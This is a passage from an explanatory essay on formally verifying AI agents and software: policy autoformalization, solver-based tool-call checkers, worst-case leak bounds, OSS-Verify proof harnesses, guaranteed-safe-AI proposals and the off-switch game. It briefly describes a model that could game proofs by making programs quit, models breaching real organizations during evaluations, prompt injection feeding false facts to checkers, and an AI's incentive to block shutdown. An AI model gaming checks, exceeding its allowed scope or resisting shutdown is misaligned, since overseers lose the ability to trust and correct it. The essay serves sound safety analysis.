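    (gate      : ∀ c, Sends c → ¬ Labelled c ∨ Listed c)
    (label     : ∀ c, CustomerData c → Labelled c)
    (addresses : ∀ c, Listed c → ¬ Outside c) :
    ∀ c, Sends c → ¬ (CustomerData c ∧ Outside c) :=
  fun c sent ⟨data, out⟩ =>
    (gate c sent).elim
      (fun unlabelled => unlabelled (label c data))
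      (fun listed => addresses c listed out)
```

Lean accepts `label` and `addresses` without evidence, just as it accepted the office robot's sensor. The line `gate` describes the checker, but is true only if everything the agent sends passes through the checker. The translation is also a premise, but it cannot appear in the theorem because it connects the formula with an English sentence.

The formula is also too strict, since customers may ask for their own records. An exception for them adds the premise that the user is who they claim to be. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that a service can authenticate callers that use a structured interface. Authentication may identify the agent that made the call, but not the person who typed the request. Zhu and Cai add that common protocols for connecting agents "do not establish trustworthy delegation".

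| Step | Unverified premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the rule | The formula means what the company meant | "Customer" leaves out former customers |
| Label the content | All customer data has the label | A file of meeting notes contains phone numbers |
| Look up the recipient | Every listed address is inside the company | A contractor left last week |
| Identify the user | The user is who they claim to be | A caller knows a customer's date of birth |
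| Intercept the call | Nothing leaves by another route | The agent writes a script that uploads the file |

### Translating the rule

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) tried four ways of translating a 1,242-word airline policy. When a language model wrote the formulas directly, they contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. Returning the errors to the model for repair produced 50 to 60 lines of valid code, but these left out many essential constraints. Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool produced about 600 lines. A language model judged that these covered around 95% of the policy, but many of the rules were too loose. Winston and colleagues' final version also needed custom instructions and manual corrections.

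One of the loose rules allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid them to cancel later. The same mistake with customer data would be to write the first of these formulas instead of the second:

- Internal(c) → Allowed(c)
- Allowed(c) ∧ CustomerData(c) → Internal(c)

Suppose the agent wants to email a customer list to an outsider. The first formula's condition is false, so the formula is true whether or not the email is allowed. Winston and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make every formula in a set true. A call goes ahead if the policy, the known facts and "this call is allowed" can all be true together. They can under the first formula, so the email is sent, but not under the second, so the checker blocks it.

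A stricter checker would allow an action only if the policy and the facts imply that it is permitted. The loose formula would do no harm in this case, because nothing implies that the email is allowed. But the policy would have to state every permission, and if someone forgot one, the agent could not do some legitimate work.

The solver's answer does not always reveal a bad translation. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied wrong translations that produce the same answer as the right one. For example, reversing a "greater than" sign may leave a solvable problem solvable. Their test set of 950 translations contained 260 such errors. They trained a language model to detect these errors, and it scored a random right translation higher than a random wrong one about 96% of the time. "Right" here means equivalent to a reference formula, which might not capture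 what the rule's writer intended.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula into English and back into logic, then use a solver to compare the two formulas. Agreement is some evidence that the translation is faithful, but a model that wrongly excludes former customers may make the same mistake both times. When Singh, Ganguly and colleagues tested round-trip translation on 488 examples, it ranked the right translation higher only about 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

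*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) catches some errors that are easier to find by comparing each translated rule with the descriptions of the agent's tools. These include rules that defeat themselves, such as one that requires the agent to look up a recipient before using any tool, including the lookup tool. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to compare generated compliance checks with a model of the tools. When the two conflict, the solver returns an example sequence of calls. Neither comparison would detect a translation that consistently misreads "customer".

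A machine-checked proof can also cover the checker itself. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean with a proof that the checker matches the specification. The specification may still misstate the policy. The policy can also be wrong, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) warns that its generated workflows may reproduce errors in the policy.

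### Choosing a translation that is too strict

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, try to ensure that if a translation is wrong, it is too strict rather than too loose. A language model proposes several formulas, and a solver works out which are stricter than which. For the customer-data rule, suppose the candidates are:

1. Send nothing outside the company.
2. Send no customer data outside the company.
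3. Send no customer payment details outside the company.

The search starts with the strictest formula and tries to loosen it. At each step, a language model considers only the cases that the looser formula would newly allow. Moving from formula 1 to formula 2 would allow outside emails without customer data, which the rule permits. Moving from formula 2 to formula 3 would allow outside emails containing customers' home addresses, which the rule forbids, so the search stops at formula 2.

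Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the chosen formula is never too loose, provided the language model never wrongly accepts a step. That condition is unproven, and if it fails, customer data may leak. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the result is too strict but safe.

For the 20 security rules that experts judged, none of the chosen formulas was too loose, whereas a majority vote among translations chose one that was too loose in 25% of cases. The narrow questions seem to matter, because when the same language model judged each whole formula against the rule, 25% of the results were too loose, and in another 30% of cases it rejected every candidate.

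Twenty successes are limited evidence. If the rules were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Acar and Goldweber tested another 152 statements and found three formulas that were too loose. There may have been more, because they inspected only those that another language model had flagged.

### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks as a way to verify what chatbots tell people about a policy. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure.

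In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a system they developed to check a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A language model translates the policy into formulas, which experts can then correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the answer. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations agree. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the policy.

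On a dataset of questions about conditional rules, the results with this setting were:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the policy | 169 | 962 |
| Answer does not follow | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689). But 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, and that 5.6% error rate is what someone who sees an approval needs to know. A checker that never approved anything would have 100% soundness. This one approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The advertised 99% therefore seems closer to soundness than to accuracy.

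An and colleagues deliberately accepted missing many correct answers to reduce wrong approvals, which may be acceptable where a wrong approval would do serious harm. However, their method improves only modestly on simpler ones. When three language models judged the answers directly and all had to agree, 30 of their 396 approvals (7.6%) were wrong, and they approved more than twice as many correct answers as An and colleagues' method did.

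In one of the paper's examples, a senior has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in low season, when admission costs $37.50. A chatbot tells her that she cannot afford it. If she pays in cash, she gets 40% off, then pays a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, for a total of $35.75. But the solver finds that she can buy $15 of credit for $9. Using credit reduces her discount to 25%, so admission and the processing fee come to $38.125 before tax. She pays $9 for the credit and the remaining $23.125 in cash, which comes to $35.34 with 10% tax.

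Two language models missed this and accepted the chatbot's answer. However, the policy charges tax on the "final expense", and the solver's result depends on reading that phrase as the amount she spends. If the park taxes the whole fee instead, she needs $35.94 with credit, and the chatbot was right. The solver cannot determine which reading the park intended.

Winston and colleagues used Amazon's tool to translate a policy, not to verify answers, so their trial does not test the 99% claim.

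AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* also lists the service's limits. The service reports problems but does not block anything, so a company that wants to stop an email has to write software that acts on the report. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. For example, a student might claim that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is fake, the service may judge the claim valid. Even with that variable, somebody would still have to examine the note.

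### Checking an airline agent's calls

Winston and colleagues used their corrected formulas to check a customer-service agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers. Before each tool call, a second language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, such as when the customer made the booking. The solver then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, the agent receives the conflicting constraints and can revise its plan up to three times.

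The agent attempted each of 50 tasks four times. With the checker, 29% of the calls that changed a record were invalid, compared with about half without it. The agent also made fewer correct calls with the checker, and its overall success rate improved only slightly. Its results were more consistent, though. Requiring success in all four attempts instead of one lowered the score by 26% with the checker and 40% without it.

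Some of the remaining invalid calls may have obeyed the policy and been wrong for another reason, such as booking the wrong flight. But Winston and colleagues used the same benchmark to find and repair some loose rules, so the checker might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Extracting facts from a conversation is also risky because the user controls part of it. Suppose a user attaches a customer list and describes it as "our public price list". If the language model extracts this false description as a fact, the solver will correctly deduce from it that the agent may send the file. A prompt injection attack, which hides instructions in material the agent will read, could supply false facts in the same way. AWS warns that its checks do not protect against such attacks.

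Yu and colleagues avoid part of this risk by making each allow-or-block decision without a language model. They tested their rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. No attack succeeded in the banking tasks, and at most 3.6% did in the other three settings. Some of the successful attacks had goals that involved no tool call, so the rules had nothing to block. In another case, the rule was looser than the policy clause it was based on.

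Checking one call at a time can also stop a task halfway, for instance after the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but before it has booked the new one. *Soteria* (2026) uses the program verifier Dafny to check the agent's whole plan before any call runs. It verifies that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible execution obeys the policy. The guarantee still depends on accurate tool descriptions.

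### How label errors add up

Suppose an agent tries to send 20 emails containing customer data to outsiders in a week, and the classifier has a 2% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one email gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the classifier misses either all 20 or none, the chance is only 2%. If it never misses more than one in a week, the chances add up to 20 × 2% = 40%.

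| Emails | All errors happen together | Errors are independent | Errors never happen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 33.2% | 40% |
| 50 | 2% | 63.6% | 100% |

From the 2% error rate alone, we can conclude only that the answer lies between the second and last columns. With 20 emails a week, an average of 0.4 leak each week in all three cases, but the cases differ in how the leaks are spread over time. If the classifier cannot read a certain spreadsheet format and all 20 emails use it, all 20 leak at once.

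*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that calculates the worst case instead of assuming independence. In its example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and emails the result to an outside supplier. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks sensitive data if the second file is sensitive, or if the first is sensitive and redaction fails.

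- **If the facts are independent**, the first file remains sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%.
- **In the worst case**, redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive, so the file remains sensitive with probability 0.1. This never coincides with the second file being sensitive, so the chance of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%.
- **In the best case**, redaction fails only when the first file is harmless, and the chance of a leak is 20%.

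A company that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would block this email only if it used the worst-case estimate. The difference can be much larger. If an agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice on a file, assuming independence gives a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance that both attempts fail. But if the tool fails because it cannot recognise a certain type of data, it will miss that data both times, and the risk remains 10%.

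An exact calculation of the worst case has to cover every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair. They prove that its result is never below the true worst case, though it may be above it.

They tested the method on sequences of actions from two benchmarks, 197 from Intercode and 377 from ATBench, leaving out cases too large for the exact calculation. With a risk limit of 20%, the methods blocked these shares of the actions that should have been blocked:

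| Method | Intercode | ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate worst case | 100% | 100% |
| Assume independence | 60.0% | 88.4% |
| Turn each probability into yes or no first | 71.6% | 83.5% |

However, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the error rates at random and counted an action as one to block if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. The results show that the approximation closely matches the exact calculation, but they do not show how often real data would leak. The method that assumes independence was also bound to do badly by this standard, because it is not designed to calculate the worst case.

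### Where the error rates come from

The accuracy of the worst-case figure depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend testing each tool on representative examples and using an upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate. If a classifier misses 2 out of 100 customer files, the 95% upper limit is about 6.2%. The worst-case figure for 20 emails is then 20 × 6.2%, or 124%, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%.

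To keep the worst case for 20 emails below 5%, the miss rate for each email must be below 0.25%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 test files with no misses. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case can approach 100% over a long series of actions, even when each error is rare.

If a company has evidence that its classifier's errors tend to occur together, the checker can use a smaller bound and block fewer harmless emails. But the claim that the errors occur together then becomes another premise, and if it is wrong, the bound may be too small.

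The method also assumes that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often. This is hard to defend for a rule against leaking customer data, since someone who wants the data will look for ways around the classifier. An attacker might ask the agent to write phone numbers as words. If the classifier misses every such email, a 2% average failure rate measured on ordinary emails does not apply to them.

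### "Do not mislead the user"

Other rules mention what people believe. Suppose thieves steal customers' home addresses but not their card numbers, and a customer asks the company's agent whether the theft affected her. The agent replies, "We have found no sign that anyone accessed your card details." This is true, so a checker that compares statements with the facts would allow it. But the customer may well conclude that the thieves took none of her data.

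A definition of deception that covers this case needs to include the listener. An agent S deceives a listener L about p if:

1. S's message causes L to believe p.
2. p is false, and S does not believe p.
3. S sends the message in order to make L believe p.

Here, p is "the thieves took none of my data". Unlike the definitions of lying discussed earlier, this one does not require S to state anything false. In symbols, with m for the message and B for "believes":

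Deceives(S, L, p) ⟺ Causes(Says(S, m), B_L p) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬B_S p ∧ Intends(S, B_L p)

The first condition does not follow from the message and the facts about the theft. In a simple countermodel, a customer receives the same message, notices that it mentions only card details, asks about the rest, and forms no false belief. A proof that the reply is deceptive therefore requires a premise such as "a customer who asks about a theft and hears only that her card is safe will believe that the thieves took nothing".

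The other conditions concern the agent. Unlike a belief-desire-intention program, a language model has no explicit list of beliefs for a checker to read. Developers could look for indirect evidence of intention by telling the agent that the customer already knows about the stolen addresses. If the agent then discusses the theft freely, it may have omitted it earlier to mislead her, or it may have been following an instruction not to reveal it.

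A company might not care whether its agent intends to mislead a customer, since the harm can be the same either way. It could forbid any message that gives a customer a false belief about a theft. Applying this rule would not require establishing what the agent believes or intends, but it would still depend on a premise about what the customer believes.

Neither Icard and colleagues nor van Ditmarsch tested their models of lying on real listeners, so their work can show what follows from a model of a listener but not whether customers resemble that model.

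The company could test the premise directly by showing the reply to a sample of customers and asking them what the thieves took. If 70 out of 100 answered "nothing", the premise would be true of most customers but not all, and the company would have to decide how many misled customers are too many. It would also need new evidence for different wording, since a small change such as "your card details are safe, but" could alter what people conclude.

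The company could instead require every reply about a theft to list every type of data taken. This rule concerns only the reply's text and the record of the theft, so a solver can check it if the labels are right. The rule prevents the false belief only if customers understand the list, which they may not if it says "tier 2 contact records" instead of "your home address".

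## Models of the environment in verified software and in proposals for provably safe AI

A software library is a set of functions that other programs can call, for instance to unpack a compressed file. Whether it crashes depends on its code, its input and the machine it runs on. A proof that it never crashes therefore needs a premise about how other programs will call it, rather than about what a customer will believe, but this premise can also be false.

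In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and Theorem, which verifies software, published OSS-Verify, a project in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) calls for "ways to prove that code is free of bugs", but each OSS-Verify theorem concerns only one test program. Such a theorem can be true while the library has a serious bug, as Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) pointed out a few weeks later in *Pre-QED*.

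Proposals for provably safe AI need a similar premise on a much larger scale. They would replace the test program with a model of the part of the world the AI system affects, which usually includes people.

### From a test to a theorem

Programmers often test a library by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. A short program called a fuzz harness passes each input to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such harnesses for many open-source libraries, and OSS-Verify reuses them. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the process has four steps:

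1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For code written in C or C++, it adds checks that make the program crash when it uses memory it shouldn't.
2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of RISC-V and the Linux operating system, and generates a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.
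3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched version.

Without the added checks, a program could read the wrong memory, keep running, and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem must also hold for every memory layout and Linux response that the formal description allows.

Claude could easily cheat in the last step by making the program quit immediately, since it would then never crash. A robot that never leaves the corridor similarly never enters an occupied room. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

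Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points (one test program each) and found hundreds of bugs in the process. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions an image decoder bug that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Random testing would be unlikely to find it.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total that averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, which nobody has to read. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

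### What users still have to trust

The checker cannot reject a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lim and colleagues list three things that people who rely on OSS-Verify have to trust:

| Trusted component | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The harness and the theorem's statement | The harness never makes the call that crashes |
| The formal description of RISC-V and Linux | A real chip handles a rare instruction differently |
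| The Rocq checker and the computer it runs on | A bug makes Rocq accept an invalid proof |

The checker is probably the least worrying of these, because people can recheck a proof with different software. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community ran several independent checkers on the proof, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

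The community also certified that the file states the right hypothesis, which is manageable for a conjecture mathematicians have known since 1859. The statement of an OSS-Verify theorem describes a processor and an operating system, so there is far more to get wrong.

The software that a verified program runs on can also contain bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which compiled Lean programs depend on. A proof about the zlib implementation could be correct and still leave its users exposed to that bug.

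OSS-Verify avoids one common gap because its theorems concern compiled code rather than source code. But an ordinary laptop runs a different compiled version of the same library, built for an Intel or Arm processor and perhaps without Claude's patches. Applying the theorems to that version requires the further premise that the two versions behave alike. Anthropic acknowledges such limits. РБК-Украина reports that OSS-Verify covers only single-threaded RISC-V programs in a modelled Linux environment, and that Anthropic does not claim verified software is free of errors.

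FlashProve, another Anthropic project, has a wider gap. It produces cryptographic proofs that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The project includes a paper describing the method, a Lean version with proofs that it works, and the code that runs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not guarantee that all three agree, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

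A mistake in the statement being proved can last for years. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys, has described a different function from the published standard since August 2024. It also alleges that the verification tool was set to accept the proof linking the code to the specification without checking it, which would explain why nobody noticed a mismatch. This is one side of a dispute between the two firms. If Symbolic Software is right, finishing the proof would not have fixed the error, because it would have shown that the code matched the wrong function.

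### Two reads from one stream

To show how a harness can hide a bug, Lim and colleagues wrote a small library with functions to open, read and close a data stream. A cursor marks the next byte to read. If a caller asks for more bytes than are left, the library should reduce the request to the number left, but it instead reduces it to the total length of the stream.

The fuzz harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once, and closes it. The cursor is at zero when the harness makes that request, so the number of bytes left equals the total length and the mistake has no effect. The theorem that this test never crashes is therefore true.

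Now suppose another program reads a 64-byte stream, whose bytes are numbered 0 to 63, in pieces of 40:

| Call | Cursor before | Bytes left | Bytes requested | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 40 | 0 to 39 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 to 79 |

On the second read, the library compares the 40 bytes requested with the stream's total length of 64, allows the read, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream. The program may crash, or it may receive unrelated data, such as a password stored in adjacent memory.

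Reading a stream in pieces is a normal way to use such a library. Anyone who concludes from the theorem that the library is safe is assuming that every program reads each stream only once. The harness does so because its author wanted a quick test, and other programs appear in neither the theorem nor its proof.

### A harness for every legal caller

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with a "verification harness", which also takes a string of bytes as input but uses the bytes to determine which functions it calls and in what order. A theorem about every input then covers long and varied sequences of calls, including two reads in a row.

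Some sequences are the caller's fault, such as reading from a stream after closing it. If the harness made such calls, it could crash even when the library was correct. So the harness follows rules about the order of calls, written in temporal logic. One of them is:

(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

G means "always", X means "at the next step", and ¬read W open means that no read happens until an open does. The formula forbids reads before the first open, and after any close until the next open. When the input would trigger an illegal read, the harness skips that read.

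AI agents extract these rules from the library's code and documentation, draft the harness, and check that the two agree. Lim and colleagues then reviewed the harnesses by hand. They built them for 29 of the 32 OSS-Verify libraries with published proofs, and counted how many of each library's public functions appear in the old and new harnesses:

| Library | Fuzz harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|
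| cgif | 100% | 100% |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cjson | 6.5% | 100% |
| pupnp | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

A few small libraries raise the average for the fuzz harnesses, and the median is 9.4%. These figures do not measure how much code the proofs cover, since one public function may call hundreds of internal ones. A high figure also does not mean that a harness calls functions in different orders. The example library's fuzz harness calls all three of its functions and still misses the bug.

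### Legal callers that the new harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues claim that a proof about a verification harness is a proof about "every well-behaved client", meaning every program that uses the library legally. This claim does not hold for the harness they print for the example library. The following points come from working through its code, not from the literature.

The harness takes the length of each stream from a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It computes the size of each read modulo 64, so no read is larger than 63 bytes, and it never makes the 64-byte read that the old harness made. It keeps at most one stream open at a time, although Lim and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that several may be open at once.

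If a programmer fixed the bug in the example library but stored the cursor in a single byte, which can only count up to 255, the cursor would return to zero at position 256. A program reading a 300-byte stream 64 bytes at a time would then read the first 256 bytes over and over. The new harness would miss this error because its streams are too short, and the old one would miss it because it reads only once.

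Both limits are easy to remove once noticed, but the harness was written for a tiny library, and the paper itself is about harnesses that leave things out. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that using AI to automate specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Lim and colleagues are cautious about this and excluded OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each have more than 2,000 public functions, because a harness for either would be too large to review properly.

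Even with a complete harness, the theorem would still rest on the premise that other people's programs follow the rules when they call the verified code. A program that reads from a closed stream is not well-behaved, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to its users. This premise is an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, like the premise that drivers stop at red lights.

### Why the stronger theorem is harder to prove

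The old harness always starts with a fresh stream, and a prover can follow its one sequence of calls from start to finish. In the new harness, the sequence can be extremely long and each call starts from the state left by earlier calls, so the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every legal call keeps true.

For the example library, the invariant is that the cursor never passes the end of the stream. Write cap for the stream's length, pos for the cursor and n for the number of bytes copied. For the corrected library, the main step looks like this in Lean:

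```
theorem read_stays_inside (cap pos n : Nat)
    (inv   : pos ≤ cap)
    (clamp : n ≤ cap - pos) :
    pos + n ≤ cap := by omega
```

The line `clamp` describes the corrected library, which never copies more than is left. The last word is a command for Lean to finish the arithmetic automatically. The conclusion is that the read stays inside the stream and that the new cursor, `pos + n`, satisfies the invariant, so the same argument applies to the next read. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to extend their safe-distance formula from one emergency stop to a whole journey.

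In the faulty library, the second premise is only n ≤ cap. The second read in the table above then gives a countermodel, with cap = 64, pos = 40 and n = 40.

Real libraries need much more complicated invariants, about structures spread across memory and about which function may change which buffer. For OSS-Verify, somebody would also have to prove these invariants for processor instructions, where most of the programmer's structure has disappeared. Lim and colleagues have not proved any of their 29 harnesses but released them as challenges. They report that just fuzzing libraries with the harnesses has already revealed new bugs.

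An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to know what to prove. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness proofs, which no program checked. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), it found all 21 when researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, but only eight when it had to work out the rule itself. With ordinary code review, it found 20 when told the rule and 11 when not. The sample is small, and later models could recall many of the older bugs from training, but a model that remembered a bug would have had that memory in both conditions.

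### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems whose mistakes could do serious harm. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

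This is Zave and Jackson's formula with the world model as the domain assumptions, the AI system as the machine and the safety specification as the requirement. The certificate can be a proof that no violation will ever occur or an upper bound on the probability of one.

Suppose the verifier proves that in the world model, the probability of an accident is at most ε. Let δ be the largest difference, for any event, between its probability in the world model and its real probability when the system is in use. Then:

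P(accident in reality) ≤ ε + δ

The verifier can calculate ε, but only evidence about the world can show how large δ is. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only that accidents happen in at most about one case in a thousand. A better proof that reduced ε to one in a billion would barely change that bound.

An AI system can also widen the gap through the actions it chooses. Suppose a cleaning robot's world model leaves out that two of its cleaning products react to produce a toxic gas. A plan that mixes them then looks as safe as any other, and the robot will choose it if it scores slightly better on other criteria. The more plans a system searches through, the more likely it is to find one whose danger is missing from the model. Evidence that the model was accurate for ordinary plans gives little reason to trust it for such a plan.

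### The lack of a model of people

The main objection to proposals for provably safe AI is that nobody has a world model good enough to prove things about most of what people want AI systems to do. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees about behaviour in the physical world would at best apply to rough approximations over short periods.

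Proving that an AI system will not harm people is difficult partly because nobody has an equation for what a patient will do after reading a chatbot's advice, as engineers have for how a car brakes. Even with perfect scientific laws, proving that a drug will not harm the patient would require measurements of her body that no doctor could take.

People also respond to the system itself. If an AI system offers cheap electricity at midnight, households will run their washing machines then, and records from before the offer will no longer describe their electricity use. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers of ordinary software also cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once real people start using it.

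The safety specification has the same problem. "Do not harm the patient" needs a definition of harm, and one that counts distress as harm might forbid an AI system from telling her that she is seriously ill. One could define harm as whatever the patient would object to on reflection, but that requires a model of human judgement.

### Conservative models, narrow domains and monitoring

Proponents reply that a world model can be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The proof then covers all of those possibilities. OSS-Verify treats Linux this way when it proves that a program works for every response in its model.

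The following example, with invented numbers, shows what this costs. An AI system schedules the charging of electric cars in a street of 100 houses. The cable can carry 500 kW, each car draws 7 kW, and the specification is that the load never exceeds the cable's limit. The number of cars that can charge together depends on what the model assumes about everything else that households use:

| Assumed limit on other use per house | Total for 100 houses | Cars that can charge together |
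|---|---|---|
| 2 kW, the highest average so far | 200 kW | 42 |
| 4 kW | 400 kW | 14 |
| 23 kW, the limit set by the main fuse | 2,300 kW | None |

The last row needs no premise about people's habits, because the fuse stops a house from drawing more. But using that row makes the proof impossible, since the cable could be overloaded even without cars. The first row gives a useful system but depends on the premise that households will behave as they have in the past. In a cold spell, electric heaters might raise other use to 5 kW per house, and the total with 42 cars would be 794 kW.

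The street is still a favourable case, because people can affect the cable only by using electricity, whereas a message can affect a reader in countless ways. A conservative model would have to include a reader who reacts disastrously to any message, so only a system that sent no messages could be proved safe.

Another reply is to start with narrow domains, where good models already exist. Some practitioners are interested in this. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. The aim they describe is only to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without authorization.

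A narrow model of the environment is useful only if the system's effects stay within the domain it covers. Tests of an AI model's hacking ability are supposed to meet this condition, because the targets are practice machines. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. No formal proof was involved, but suppose engineers had used a description of the network with no route to the outside to prove that a model under test could attack only the practice machines. The proof could have been correct and the breaches could still have happened, because the absence of an outside route would have been a premise of the proof.

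Engineers could easily test that premise before each evaluation by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines, and cancel the run if they succeeded. They have no similar check for how a patient will take a chatbot's advice.

The third reply is that a runtime monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system if sensor readings contradict the world model. A cable takes time to overheat, so in the cold spell a monitor could detect the 794 kW load and stop all the charging in time. That would bring the load down to 500 kW, just within the limit. At 6 kW per house, however, the load would be 600 kW even with no cars charging, so the backup could not keep the street within the limit. Monitoring also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

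### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue the approach, with Dalrymple as programme director. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do.

By January 2026, Dalrymple was publicly less hopeful about guarantees. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the *Guardian* that the science needed before people could rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best option was to "control and mitigate the downsides", and he did not point to a finished gatekeeper. His objection differs from Dickson's. It concerns time and money, so it does not imply that the mathematics cannot work.

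Mint describes Dalrymple's work as developing ways to safeguard the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as energy networks. Energy networks are one of the more promising places to try the approach, because engineers already have good models of cables and transformers, and sensors can measure the load. The premises about how people use electricity would still need checking, especially once an AI system starts to influence when they use it.

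## An AI system that defers to a human with an off switch

If nobody can model people well enough to prove that an AI system will never harm them, people may at least want to be able to switch it off. But a system with a goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that the system should try to do what a human wants while being unsure what that is. They proved that such a system has a reason to leave its switch working if the human judges correctly. Whether the result applies to a real system depends mainly on how often the human is wrong and what the system believes about her.

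### The game and its proof

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot does not. It has three options:

- It can bypass the switch and act, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
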